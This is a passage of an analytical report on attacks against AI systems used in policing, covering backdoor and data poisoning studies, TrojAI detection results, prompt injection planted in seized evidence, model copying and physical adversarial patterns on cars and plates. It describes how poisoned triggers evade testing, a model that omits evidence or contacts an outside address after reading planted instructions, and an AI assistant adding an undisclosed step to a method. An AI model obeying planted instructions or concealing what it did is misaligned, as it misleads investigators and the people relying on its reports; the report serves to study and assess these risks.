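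A toy model shows the same thing in numbers. Let k be 1 if the bag contains a knife and 0 if not, let t be 1 if it contains the star and 0 if not, and let the model answer "search" when the score

s = 5k + w·t − 2

is above zero. A bag with a knife scores 3 and a bag without one scores −2. The weight w belongs to the star. In ordinary images t is 0, so w has no effect on their scores and they give training no reason to change it. Only the poisoned images do, and they push it down until 5 + w − 2 is below zero. With w at −6, a knife with the star scores −3 and passes as clear, while a knife alone still scores 3. (A real network has no separate weight for stars, so ordinary images can interfere with the link to some extent.)

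A standard acceptance test will pass this model. If e is the error rate on ordinary images, a the attack success rate and q the share of test images that contain the trigger, the tester measures

(1 − q)·e + q·a

With e at 4% and q at zero, the result is 4%, the same as for a clean model. Even if one test image in 10,000 contained the star and the attack worked 95% of the time, the result would be 4.009%. A larger test of the same kind doesn't help, because the tester has to try the trigger and doesn't know what it is. Guessing is impractical, because a black-and-white patch of only 5 by 5 pixels, placed anywhere in a 100 by 100 picture, allows about 300 billion combinations of pattern and position.

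Experiments confirm that accuracy on ordinary inputs does not show whether a model has a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned adapters, small add-on files that fit a language model to a particular task. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% however many poisoned examples were used, while the backdoor went from useless to almost always effective.

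### Early experiments on face recognition

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) set out to show that an attacker can plant a backdoor without knowing the model or controlling much of the training data. They poisoned a training set of about 600,000 images used for open-source face recognition systems. Around 50 poisoned images, or 0.008% of the total, were enough to make the system identify anyone wearing a particular pattern as a chosen person more than 90% of the time. The trigger could be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses. Five poisoned images were enough for a narrower backdoor that responded only to inputs resembling one chosen picture.

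The researchers imagined a building that uses face recognition instead of staff badges, and an insider on the team that collects the training photos. Such a system picks from a fixed list of people. A police system compares templates with a watchlist that the force loads after training, so the attacker could not simply train it to output a particular name. The trigger would have to move the wearer's template towards or away from somebody's photo, which would take a different experiment to test.

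In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested seven everyday objects as triggers, using 3,205 photos of 10 volunteers. The attacks could be highly successful, but only when carefully configured. Four leading defences failed because they relied on assumptions that hold for digital patterns but not for physical objects. The number of volunteers is small, as in most of the clothing studies, but the defences' failure is still informative because their designers had presented them as general.

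Later work has made the triggers less conspicuous. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes attacks that use make-up, hats or glasses, and notes that repairing a large face recognition system afterwards takes a lot of computing. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for working out which accessory a compromised network responds to. The correct accessory, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, was among the method's top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for trying everything. An attacker could also target the software that checks for masks and printed photos before the face matcher runs. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) found very little research on this, although a backdoor there could let a printed photo through even if the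 face matcher had no backdoor.

### How many poisoned items an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of training data that is poisoned matters. Researchers used to express the amount of poison this way, which suggested that bigger training sets were safer, because an attacker would have to place ten million documents to poison 0.1% of a set of ten billion. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smaller ones.

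The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured it by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how unpredictable each piece of text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 for every size of model. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The same 250 documents were enough for the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of the training text, and for the largest, where their share was more than 20 times smaller, at 0.00016%.

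Souly and colleagues got similar results when they used poisoned data to make models switch from English to German. They also got similar results when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. The models also kept their scores on standard benchmarks.

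Other experiments needed more or fewer than 250 poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) planted a hidden tool call (an action the model takes through other software) in a model with about four billion parameters. In 161 training runs, no backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and attacks often succeeded only from about 1,000. In the adapter experiments, about 23 examples were enough for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion. The papers planted different behaviours and defined success differently, so the totals aren't comparable, but all three suggest that a large training set is poor protection.

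*SilentCall* also found an upper limit on the share of poisoned data. With too little clean data, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which made the attack easy to detect. The attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor, but no more of them than clean examples.

The toy model suggests why the number matters more than the share, since clean images did nothing to the star's weight. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) works out a fuller version for a single artificial neuron. If π is the poisoned share of the data, the trigger strength α needed for a given success rate grows as

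α ∝ π^(−1/2) for a model with fixed features

α ∝ π^(−1/4) for a model that learns its own features

If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger in the first case but only 10 times stronger in the second. A learned feature can become a detector for the trigger, which makes weak triggers more effective. The share still matters in this theory, though much less than one would expect, so the theory explains only part of what Souly and colleagues observed.

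The largest gap in the evidence is that Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Producing gibberish is also much simpler than leaving one person's name out of a summary, which might take more examples to teach.

### Publishing data, working inside and supplying the model

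The easiest way to poison training data is to publish something and wait for a developer to collect it. This can work against language models, which learn from the public web, and against image models whose developers download pictures in bulk. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images, for about $60. That share is about 40,000 images. The attacker cannot be sure that a developer will keep them, or that the resulting model will end up in a police product.

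An insider can put items straight into the right training set and so needs far fewer of them. Chen and colleagues assumed the attacker was a single dishonest member of a data collection team. Outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples are in a similar position, although Souly and colleagues say researchers have studied the feasibility of this kind of attack less.

A malicious supplier may build the model itself, and so have no developer to hide from. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most research assumes an outsider who poisons at most 5% of the data, while a dishonest model builder could poison all of it. A defence that has passed tests only at 5% may therefore fail against the builder. Someone who has the finished model can also add a backdoor without touching the training data, by editing the model's parameters directly or hiding the backdoor in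 the network's design.

Outsiders cannot easily alter custody photos and other controlled collections, so the main risk to a face matcher comes from its supplier. Anyone who publishes text, however, could in principle have contributed to the training data of a general language model that summarises evidence.

### What TrojAI found about detection

In 2020, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme called TrojAI. Its aim was to find out whether a buyer can detect a backdoor, also called a Trojan, in a finished model without seeing its training data. In each round, NIST and other testers built a collection of clean and backdoored models and kept some of them secret. Research teams submitted software that estimated the probability that a model contained a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026)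 describes the results.

Two methods for detecting backdoors dominated. In weight analysis, a team looks for statistical differences between the parameters of many models known to be clean or backdoored. This is fast, but it worked worse on large models. Trigger inversion uses gradients to search for the trigger itself, a small pattern that makes many different inputs produce the same output. The software repeats the search for each possible output, and if one output needs an unusually small pattern, the model is suspect. This method requires much more computing but was arguably the most successful.

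The main measure was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists the best trigger-inversion result for some of the rounds.

| Models tested | Date of round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 |
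| Sentiment of a text | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Detection of hostile network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

Reese and colleagues list such scores for 17 rounds out of 26, and the missing ones may well have been worse.

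A detector with an AUC of 0.93 might, for example, catch 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 15% of clean ones, so the score should not be read as a detection rate. Such a detector would be useful in a competition where about half of the models have backdoors, as in one of the image rounds. But if only 10 of 1,000 models on the market had backdoors, it would flag eight or nine of them along with about 149 clean ones, and roughly 95% of its warnings would be false. The same effect occurs when a system scans a crowd containing few wanted people.

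The perfect score on language models came in a round where the backdoors made the model produce a fixed sentence. Once the first word of such a sentence appears, the poisoned model continues with the rest at an unusually high probability, whatever the prompt. One winning method, BAIT, looks for this pattern by trying each word in the vocabulary as a possible first word. If the hidden behaviour were to leave things out of a summary, there would be no fixed sentence to find. The report calls large language models an unsolved challenge, and the programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

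Weaker backdoors were harder to detect, at least in language models. The testers ran the four best detectors, all of which had scored 1.00 in the official round, on 12 models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker backdoors had lowered the typical AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, but an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly has good reason to accept a lower success rate if the backdoor is harder to detect.

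Detectors also tended to work best in the round they were built for. When the testers ran image detectors from one round on models from another, some that had done well in their own round did poorly, although one group of teams improved from round to round. A police force would have the same difficulty using these detectors on a commercial model unlike any in the programme.

Some clean models have what the report calls natural trojans, which are learned shortcuts such as recognising a waterbird by the water behind it. A detector may flag these shortcuts as backdoors. The warning is not really false, because an attacker could exploit such a shortcut, but it doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the model.

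A detector's warning is more useful if people can recognise the trigger, because investigators can then search old footage for it. One TrojAI team entered a competition in which 100 people chose one of eight descriptions for each reconstructed trigger. 92% correctly identified a clownfish, but only 3% identified an apple, below the 12.5% expected from guessing.

Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. In one test on street-sign classifiers, a repair method reduced the attack's success rate to 17.8% when it had suitable reference pictures and to 29.0% when the pictures came from another source.

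*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that a backdoor planted through data alone can't be hidden as securely as an encrypted message, although some researchers have suspected that backdoors could be. In its experiments, a defender with full access to the model could reconstruct simple triggers with about as many examples as the attacker had needed to plant them. When triggers combined nine conditions, some runs failed to reconstruct them within 10,000 examples, and with ten conditions, most runs failed. The argument doesn't cover a supplier who plants a backdoor by editing the model's parameters directly.

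### Altered photos and later models

People can also use poisoning to protect themselves. Some companies collect people's photos from the web and sell face searches to the police. Fawkes, an academic tool released in July 2020, lets people alter their photos slightly before posting them, so that a system built from those photos will fail to recognise their faces in unaltered pictures, such as frames from a security camera. LowKey, released in January 2021, works on the same principle.

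Let g(x) be the template that a network g calculates from a new picture x. The system returns the person whose stored photo x′ has the smallest distance

|g(x) − g(x′)|

Altering a photo moves its template, g(x′), away from the templates of the person's ordinary photos, so a new picture of that person ends up closer to somebody else's template. Researchers call this data poisoning, although here the network is already trained and the altered photos corrupt only its reference collection.

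In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) tested both tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They altered all the stored photos of one person at a time and repeated the test for 20 people. The tools worked against an ordinary network, where the error rate was between 55% and 77% for protected people and 8% for everyone else.

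The protection failed once the company changed its network. The company still has the old photos, so it can recalculate every template with a new network h in place of g, and an alteration designed for g may barely move h(x′). The first version of Fawkes worked only against the network it had targeted. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate in one newer network but failed against MagFace, a network published the month before. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

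A company that doesn't want to wait can train its network to resist the tool. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public software on photos of half the celebrities and trained a network to give altered and unaltered photos of the same person similar templates. The error rate for protected people then fell to about the average for everyone. The researchers also built a detector that recognised altered photos with 99.8% precision, so using the tool could draw attention to its user.

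These results arise because people have to alter their photos before they know which networks will be used on them. The alteration can't be changed once a photo is posted, and it has to defeat every network built while the face remains recognisable. If each new network had a 20% chance of recognising the face despite the alteration, independently of the others, the chance of defeating ten in a row would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Switching to a better tool later does not protect the photos already posted. The new version of Fawkes had completely defeated one network, but when half of a person's photos carried the old alteration and half the new one, that network was wrong only 6% of the time. A single unaltered photo also weakened the protection considerably, and most people already have some online.

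In an evasion attack, the order is reversed. The police force installs its software first, and the wearer can then choose a pattern suited to that software.

The experiment used clean, well-aligned celebrity photos, which probably made recognition easier than it would be from CCTV. But it counted only the top match, while police may look through 50 candidates, so the real protection could be even weaker than the experiment found. *AuraMask* (2026) presents a newer approach, with alterations meant to look like attractive photo filters. It was tested on current recognition models, so the results cannot show how well it will work against later ones. None of these tools affects custody photos, because the police take those themselves.

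Being able to retrain also helps against backdoors, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and a developer who finds them later can remove them and train again. Retraining on the same data would plant the backdoor again. Light retraining may not remove it either. Reese and colleagues cite early image backdoors that survived when other developers adapted the model to a new task, and language-model backdoors that survived safety training. A police force that has bought a finished model usually cannot retrain it and depends on the supplier.

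### Instructions hidden in evidence

Prompt injection requires no access to the training data. Suppose that police seize a laptop and ask a language model to summarise a document on it that lists 40 deliveries. Someone has added a line instructing summarising software to leave out the deliveries made on Tuesdays. An officer who reads the document will see the strange line and probably become suspicious. The model cannot reliably distinguish the officer's request from instructions in the document. If it follows the added line, the officer gets a fluent summary of 34 deliveries with no sign that six are missing.

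Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* that digital forensics is unusually exposed to prompt injection, because the suspect wrote much of the material and the examiner must read it. They distinguish instructions from false claims, such as an invented timestamp. A false claim can mislead a person as well as a model, and software that looks for hidden instructions will not find it. They also describe a "perception gap", in which the model reads something the examiner doesn't see, such as white text on a white page.

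The researchers planted notes on disk images (complete copies of a drive) that contained made-up evidence. They connected a small language model running on their own computer to Autopsy, a widely used forensic program. In the first demonstration, the disk held two photographs of rhinoceroses and a note claiming that they showed a different animal. When asked for pictures of rhinoceroses, the model answered that there were none, but mentioned the note. It had received only text from Autopsy, not the photographs. When the researchers gave it access to the photographs, it pointed out that they contradicted the note.

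The other two demonstrations required the examiner to have given the model more permissions. In one, the model saved to the examiner's computer a false warning that the evidence was unreliable. In the other, it contacted an outside web address, which could alert a suspect that the police were examining the device. The model did this even though it had raised the possibility of an attack in its written reasoning.

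Breitinger and colleagues report a single run of each demonstration and say that these runs are not measurements. In wider testing, the attack often failed because the model never opened the note, and it worked less often on larger models. The researchers have not tested the commercial products that police buy. Every customer gets the same built-in instructions with these products, so a suspect with a copy could practise the attack on it beforehand.

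There is no known measurement of how often prompt injection succeeds against police report-writing tools or commercial evidence summarisers. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists prompt attacks among the risks of language models in policing. Breitinger and colleagues found no benchmark that tests whether planted text ends up in a forensic conclusion.

Attacks tested in other fields have had different results. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on a system that answers questions from a collection of documents, in which planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer more than 90% of the time. But Breitinger and colleagues cite a study by Thornton in which false comments claiming that code had already been checked did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models. An evidence summariser could plausibly be as vulnerable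 as the question-answering system or as resistant as the code-reviewing models.

In these attacks, the attacker only needs to own a device that the police might seize, or to send a message to someone who owns one. When a tool drafts reports from body-camera audio, anyone within range of the microphone supplies part of the input, though this does not show that a spoken instruction would work. Checking the summary against the original files helps if the examiner can see everything the model read.

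### Copied models and recovered training data

A linear model is the easiest to copy through its answers. One that takes 10,000 pixels as input has 10,000 weights and one constant. If the attacker can submit any picture and see the exact score, an all-black picture reveals the constant, and a picture with one white pixel reveals that pixel's weight. The attacker can therefore copy the model perfectly with 10,001 queries. A neural network is harder to copy exactly, but the attacker can train a substitute on its answers. A yes-or-no answer gives the attacker far less information than an exact score.

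Training data can leak in a similar way. Models often give more confident answers on examples from their training set than on new ones, so unusually high confidence on a photo suggests that it was in the training set. For a model trained on custody photos, this could reveal that someone was arrested. Recovered faces would also help an attacker train a better substitute model.

Reese and colleagues warn that people with legitimate access can steal a model's weights as well as poison its data. An insider who steals the weights does not need to query the model. An attacker with an exact copy has to guess only the camera, the distance and the lighting.

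## Field trials with real cameras, distances and light

In a field trial, researchers put a printed pattern in front of a real camera and record what the software does as the distance, angle and light change. Field trials are slow and expensive, so most use a single vehicle. Such a trial can show that an attack works outdoors, but it is weak evidence about whether the attack works on other vehicles.

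### A printed border around one number plate

In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), of the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether someone with little money or technical knowledge could make a plate reader fail. They targeted fast-alpr, an open-source reader in which one network finds the plate and another reads the characters. They had the weights of both networks, so the attack was white-box.

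The researchers designed printed borders to surround one car's plate without covering any of it. They intended one border to prevent a correct reading and another to make the software report a chosen wrong plate. The chosen plate differed from the real one in only two characters, and a completely different plate would presumably be harder to imitate.

The researchers photographed the plate with each border and without one, from 90 positions between 1.5 and 15 metres away and up to 6 metres to either side. They did this in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights and at night with a camera flash. In full sun they also photographed it from a drone at heights of 0.5 to 3.5 metres.

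| Result | Best light | All physical photos | Digital test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in correct readings, disruption border | 60.0% (full sun) | 49.2% | 72.5% |
| Fall in correct readings, impersonation border | not stated | 39.8% | 56.7% |
| Chosen wrong plate reported | 17.8% (dusk) | 13.8% | 15.9% |

The 60% and 18% in the paper's abstract come from different borders in different light, so no single border produced both figures. The 60% is also a proportional fall. If the software read 80 of 100 plates correctly without the border, it would read 32 with it, not 20.

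At dusk, impersonation succeeded in about 16 of 90 photos. The best result from several lighting conditions tends to be partly luck, so 13.8% is the safer estimate. An attacker could do better with other methods, though. Kalidasu and Ganapathy cite an earlier physical attack, by Zha and others, that used an electronic device and succeeded 91.4% of the time.

With the camera flash, the disruption border improved the software's performance. Correct readings rose by 35%, and the number of plates the software failed to find fell by 44.3%. The researchers believe that the border helped the software find the plate. Once it had, the characters were easy to read because number plates reflect light straight back towards its source. Many police plate readers rely on the same reflection when they light the plate with infrared, so the flash photos may be the closest of the four conditions to real use,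 but the researchers did not test an infrared camera.

The trial had no random border as a control. One would have been useful, because the flash result shows that a border can affect the reading in ways its designers did not intend. The digital test is a partial substitute. The researchers pasted the borders into 358 photos and compared the full design with weaker ones, each made without one part of their method. Of every 100 previously correct readings, the full design left about 27 correct, and the weaker ones, which the researchers considered failures, left about 55. The weaker borders were still optimised, however, so the effect of a random one is unknown.

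The photos were also single stills taken with a phone or a drone, whereas a roadside reader may capture several frames as a car passes. Suppose that a reader gets an ordinary plate right in 90% of frames and that the border reduces this by 60%, to 36%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one correct reading in five frames is

1 − 0.64⁵ = 0.89

or 89%. The real figure could be much lower, because neighbouring frames tend to fail together, and the software would still have to work out which of its readings was right. Only a test with a moving car and a working reader could settle this.

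A misread plate does not necessarily hide the car either. According to a 2024 company presentation quoted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* (Schneier, 2026), police who lack a full plate number can search Flock's records by decals, bumper stickers and roof racks. An unusual plate border might give them another feature to search for.

### A whole car in camouflage

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered a full-size Peugeot 307 with a printed film. They had designed the pattern on a computer to fool YOLOv3, an older detector. It was made for a different car, so they had to rescale it, cut it into sections and blend the seams. They took 394 photos of the plain and camouflaged car, from all sides at two distances and from a roof about two storeys up, and ran six downloadable detectors on them.

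The table shows the share of cars that each detector missed. The paper gives digital results for only three of the six.

| Detector | Digital, plain | Digital, camouflaged | Real, plain | Real, camouflaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% | 59.5% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% | 63.2% | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% | 63.3% | 0% | 2.5% |
| YOLO11 | – | – | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| SSD | – | – | 14.1% | 12.7% |
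| Faster R-CNN | – | – | 13.6% | 10.4% |

The camouflage raised YOLOv5's miss rate by 30.7 percentage points in the digital test and by 13.1 outdoors. Di and colleagues describe this as a loss of about 60% of the effect, but they chose the detector on which the camouflage lost the least of its effect. The loss was 83% on YOLOv8 and 95% on RT-DETR.

This comparison probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the digital pictures were harder to begin with. YOLOv5 missed 29% of plain cars in them and only 4% outdoors, and if a detector barely recognises a car, a small change is enough to make it miss the car.

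Two of the detectors missed the camouflaged car less often than the plain one. The bright pattern may have made the car stand out, but the researchers also mention a simpler explanation, which is that the light was different. The film took about a week to make and fit, so the two sets of photos were taken on different days. If a change of day can lower a miss rate by three points, it can presumably raise one by as much. The increases for YOLO11 and RT-DETR are no larger than that, so they are not good evidence that the camouflage had any effect. The increase for YOLOv5 is too large to dismiss in this way, but the researchers did not test a film with a random pattern, which might also have confused the detector.

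Di and colleagues took 200 more photos of the camouflaged car between late afternoon and twilight. YOLOv5 now missed 7.6% of the cars, Faster R-CNN 0.5% and SSD none. They conclude that dim light weakens the camouflage because the camera no longer records its details. That is plausible, but they give no evening results for the plain car, and Faster R-CNN had missed the plain car 13.6% of the time by day. The evening photos must therefore have been easier for some reason unrelated to the camouflage.

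In photos taken from a drone, the detectors labelled the camouflaged car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. Photos from above show mostly the roof, which the film covered completely, and not the wheels. These results come from only 26 photos, with no miss rate and no uncamouflaged car for comparison.

### Why outdoor results fall short of digital ones

In a digital test, software adds the adversarial pattern to the image in exactly the right colours. For a field trial, the pattern has to be printed, and a printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can. The printed film then stretches over the car's curved metal, and sunlight and shadow change the colours again. As the car moves, different sides of it face the camera.

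Distance has a more regular effect. An object of width W at distance d appears in the picture with a width of

p = kW/d

pixels, where k depends on the camera. Take a camera with k equal to 1,000. At 5 metres, a car 4 metres long is 800 pixels wide in the picture, and a detail of the pattern 5 centimetres wide covers 10 pixels. At 50 metres, the car is still 80 pixels wide, which is usually enough for a detector, but the detail has shrunk to one pixel and blurs into its neighbours. There is thus a range of distances at which the camera can see the car but not the pattern. A larger pattern would work from farther away, though it can't be larger than the car.

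The loss of effect between digital tests and field trials varies greatly. The disruption border kept about two thirds of its digital effect, and the impersonation border kept nearly all of its success rate. The camouflage kept between 5% and 43% of its effect, depending on the detector. One likely reason is that the Texas researchers designed their borders from photos of the same car and plate that they later tested, while Di's team moved a pattern from one car to another. The losses in the clothing and face-paint experiments were different again. A police force therefore can't predict how well an attack will work on the street by subtracting a standard amount from its digital success rate.

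### One Toyota and one Flock camera

Only one of these demonstrations, from Bill Swearingen's noRecognition project, targeted a commercial product. Swearingen, a US cybersecurity professional, spent a year building software that generates patterns and refines them by trial and error on detectors. He presented the project in August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas.

*AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (Fast Company, 2026) reports that Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests. The size of that search doesn't show how strong the evidence is. If a useless pattern had a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test by luck, that many tests would produce about 32 apparent successes. To separate these from real successes, someone would have to retest the winning patterns on new pictures and report how often they worked. Neither this article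 nor Cluley's *An "invisible" car?* (2026) gives a success rate for any detector.

TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that the software has produced patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detectors Swearingen tried. This probably means a different pattern for each detector rather than one that defeats them all, because Swearingen told Fast Company that he could beat any single model but was still searching for one pattern that works on many at once. Someone who doesn't know which detector a camera uses would need that universal pattern.

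The news reports also differ on what the 11 detectors are. TechSpot writes that they include software used in systems "associated with" Flock's plate readers, Axon's body cameras and Clearview AI, a face-search company. Cluley calls it the software behind those products. Even if the companies use these open-source models, they may have retrained them, and they choose their own cameras and thresholds, so the millions of digital tests did not test Flock's product.

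In a live demonstration, Swearingen and Donut Media, which makes videos about cars, wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in an adversarial pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch, adding that the wheels had been a problem. Cluley reported that the camera recorded the car but its software logged nothing. Carscoops headlined its report, *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), with the claim that Flock's cameras "couldn't tell it was a car".

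Donut Media's video of the test, described in Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), supports a more modest claim. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the whole body was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows. Swearingen says the camera saves a photo only if its confidence is at least 75%, so the score for the car may have been just below that. Neither Carscoops nor Cluley quotes a response from Flock.

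Covering a car's windows removes a feature that detectors use to recognise cars, whatever is printed on the film. Di's team noticed that uncovered windows, wheels and headlights sometimes let detectors recognise their camouflaged Peugeot. Testing whether Swearingen's pattern mattered would have required wrapping the same car, windows included, in plain film and driving it past the same camera. The articles mention no such control.

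They don't give the number of passes either, or how often this camera misses ordinary cars. Tsui cites Roseville, where 29% of readings were correct, but that figure covers only alerts, so it can't serve as a baseline for missed cars. A single miss could be chance, but ten misses in ten passes with the pattern, against ten detections in ten passes with plain film, would be convincing.

Swearingen keeps the strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train their software on them, which also means outsiders cannot check them. The project's crowdfunding campaign, which offers patterned clothing, had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company wrote about it. The car is not evidence that the clothes work, because people have a different shape and the detector uses different features to recognize them.

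The demonstration shows that a Flock camera can fail to trigger on a car in plain view, but the method blocked the car's windows and made it easy for passers-by to remember. Carscoops called the demonstration an interesting but wildly impractical proof of concept.

### RAND's case that attacks are impractical

In a 2022 study for the US Department of Defense, the US research institute RAND examined how practical such attacks were. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable vehicle from aircraft and other sensors. They concluded that the attacks posed less risk than academic research implied, because they were hard to carry out and simpler ways of hiding were often cheaper and more effective.

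They began with a digital experiment on how much an attacker's knowledge helps. They trained a small network on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10, where it classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, varying what the attacker knew.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters | 65 points |
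| Training data and network design | 63 points |
| Network design only | 58 points |
| Training data only | 57 points |
| Neither | 55 points |

Even the attacker who knew nothing about the model reduced its accuracy to 18%, so keeping the model secret protected it very little. But this attacker could change every pixel and had training pictures from the same CIFAR-10 collection as the model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this similarity may explain why the black-box attack did so well. When they blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different source, the attack became two points weaker. It would probably weaken more for an outsider who had to collect pictures from scratch to attack a product with an unknown camera.

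For the physical trial, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They attached printed patches to the Jeep, placed others on the ground along its route, and tested three detectors whose details they knew. The patches had reduced detection almost to zero in digital tests, but in the real footage they stopped working once the drone was above roughly 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer make out the pattern. In an example from 100 feet, the detector wrongly drew boxes around two objects instead of one, but an analyst would still have looked at the spot.

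The team also filmed the Jeep without patches, and the detectors located it in most frames, but one of them often labelled it a building. This is a reason to be careful with Di's drone photos, since a detector may well mislabel even an unpatched vehicle when the camera is directly overhead. RAND's trial used only one vehicle at one site, and the report illustrates the effect of height with example frames rather than detection rates, so the limit of 100 feet is approximate.

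Zhang and colleagues then considered a real military sensor, which might be many kilometres away. They estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field, which no vehicle can carry. They also calculated that an attack that fools 99% of frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video with 30 frames a second. (This again assumes that the frames fail independently.)

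The best direct evidence for simpler methods comes from RAND's work on sound, not vehicles. A speaker-recognition system identified 82% of speakers correctly. A sophisticated adversarial attack lowered this to 70%, while adding static lowered it to 56% and reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair, because other researchers had designed the sophisticated attack to mislead transcription software. For vehicles, it is reasonable to judge that simpler concealment is cheaper, but RAND's drone trial did not compare patches with a tarpaulin or a garage.

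### Which of RAND's premises have changed

The premise about skill has changed the most. RAND expected an attacker to invest heavily in developing a working attack. Kalidasu and Ganapathy spent less than $100, not counting the evaluation, and about half of that went to the print shop. They gave high-level instructions to ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote all the code and suggested both of the trial's main technical ideas. In the digital tests, leaving out either idea roughly doubled the number of correct readings. Both assistants now have more capable successors, so the same work is probably easier.

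The trial doesn't measure how much the AI helped, because nobody attempted the same task without it. The two researchers also knew the literature well enough to recognise a good suggestion. One of the AI assistants added an undisclosed step to the method, which a beginner might not have noticed. Swearingen also used AI throughout, but he is a security professional and worked on his patterns for a year.

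Attackers' need for information about the target has changed less. The Texas researchers had the reader's weights, which the supplier of a commercial product would normally keep secret. They do not claim that their borders would work on another plate, vehicle or reader. To avoid helping real attackers, they did not test commercial systems or release their software. Di's pattern had a small effect outdoors on detectors it was not designed for. The Flock demonstration is the only sign from these trials that an attacker without the supplier's model can succeed outdoors, and it required covered windows.

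RAND's argument about distance concerns military sensors that are kilometres away, so it doesn't apply to roadside cameras. The Texas photos were all taken within about 15 metres of the plate, where a camera can still resolve a printed pattern. The 30-metre limit from the Jeep trial should therefore reassure drone operators more than police forces that use roadside plate readers.

Simpler methods are still cheaper for most criminals. A car thief can put a stolen plate on the car, as some did in Los Angeles. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) reports that other people damage the equipment itself. Neither method requires a model, a printer or a particular kind of light.

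But both are crimes, and some people who want to avoid plate readers object to surveillance and have no other reason to break the law. RAND did not have to consider such people, because a wartime enemy does not care about traffic law. Kalidasu and Ganapathy made legality a condition of their trial because police might struggle to stop an attack that does not clearly violate any law. They argue that their border is legal in Texas, but this is their own reading of the law, not a court's ruling. If they are right, the attack's main advantage over a stolen plate is that it is legal, since it works less often and costs more.

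## Product tests, recorded incidents and surveys of practitioners

Official laboratories can test face products from dozens of suppliers on the same attacks. They concentrate on presentation attacks, such as masks and printed photos, and on morphed document photos. An attacker needs no knowledge of the model to carry out either kind.

### Two error rates for fake faces

Software that looks for presentation attacks, often sold as "liveness detection", gives each picture a score and rejects the picture if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The international testing standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines an error rate for each of its two possible mistakes:

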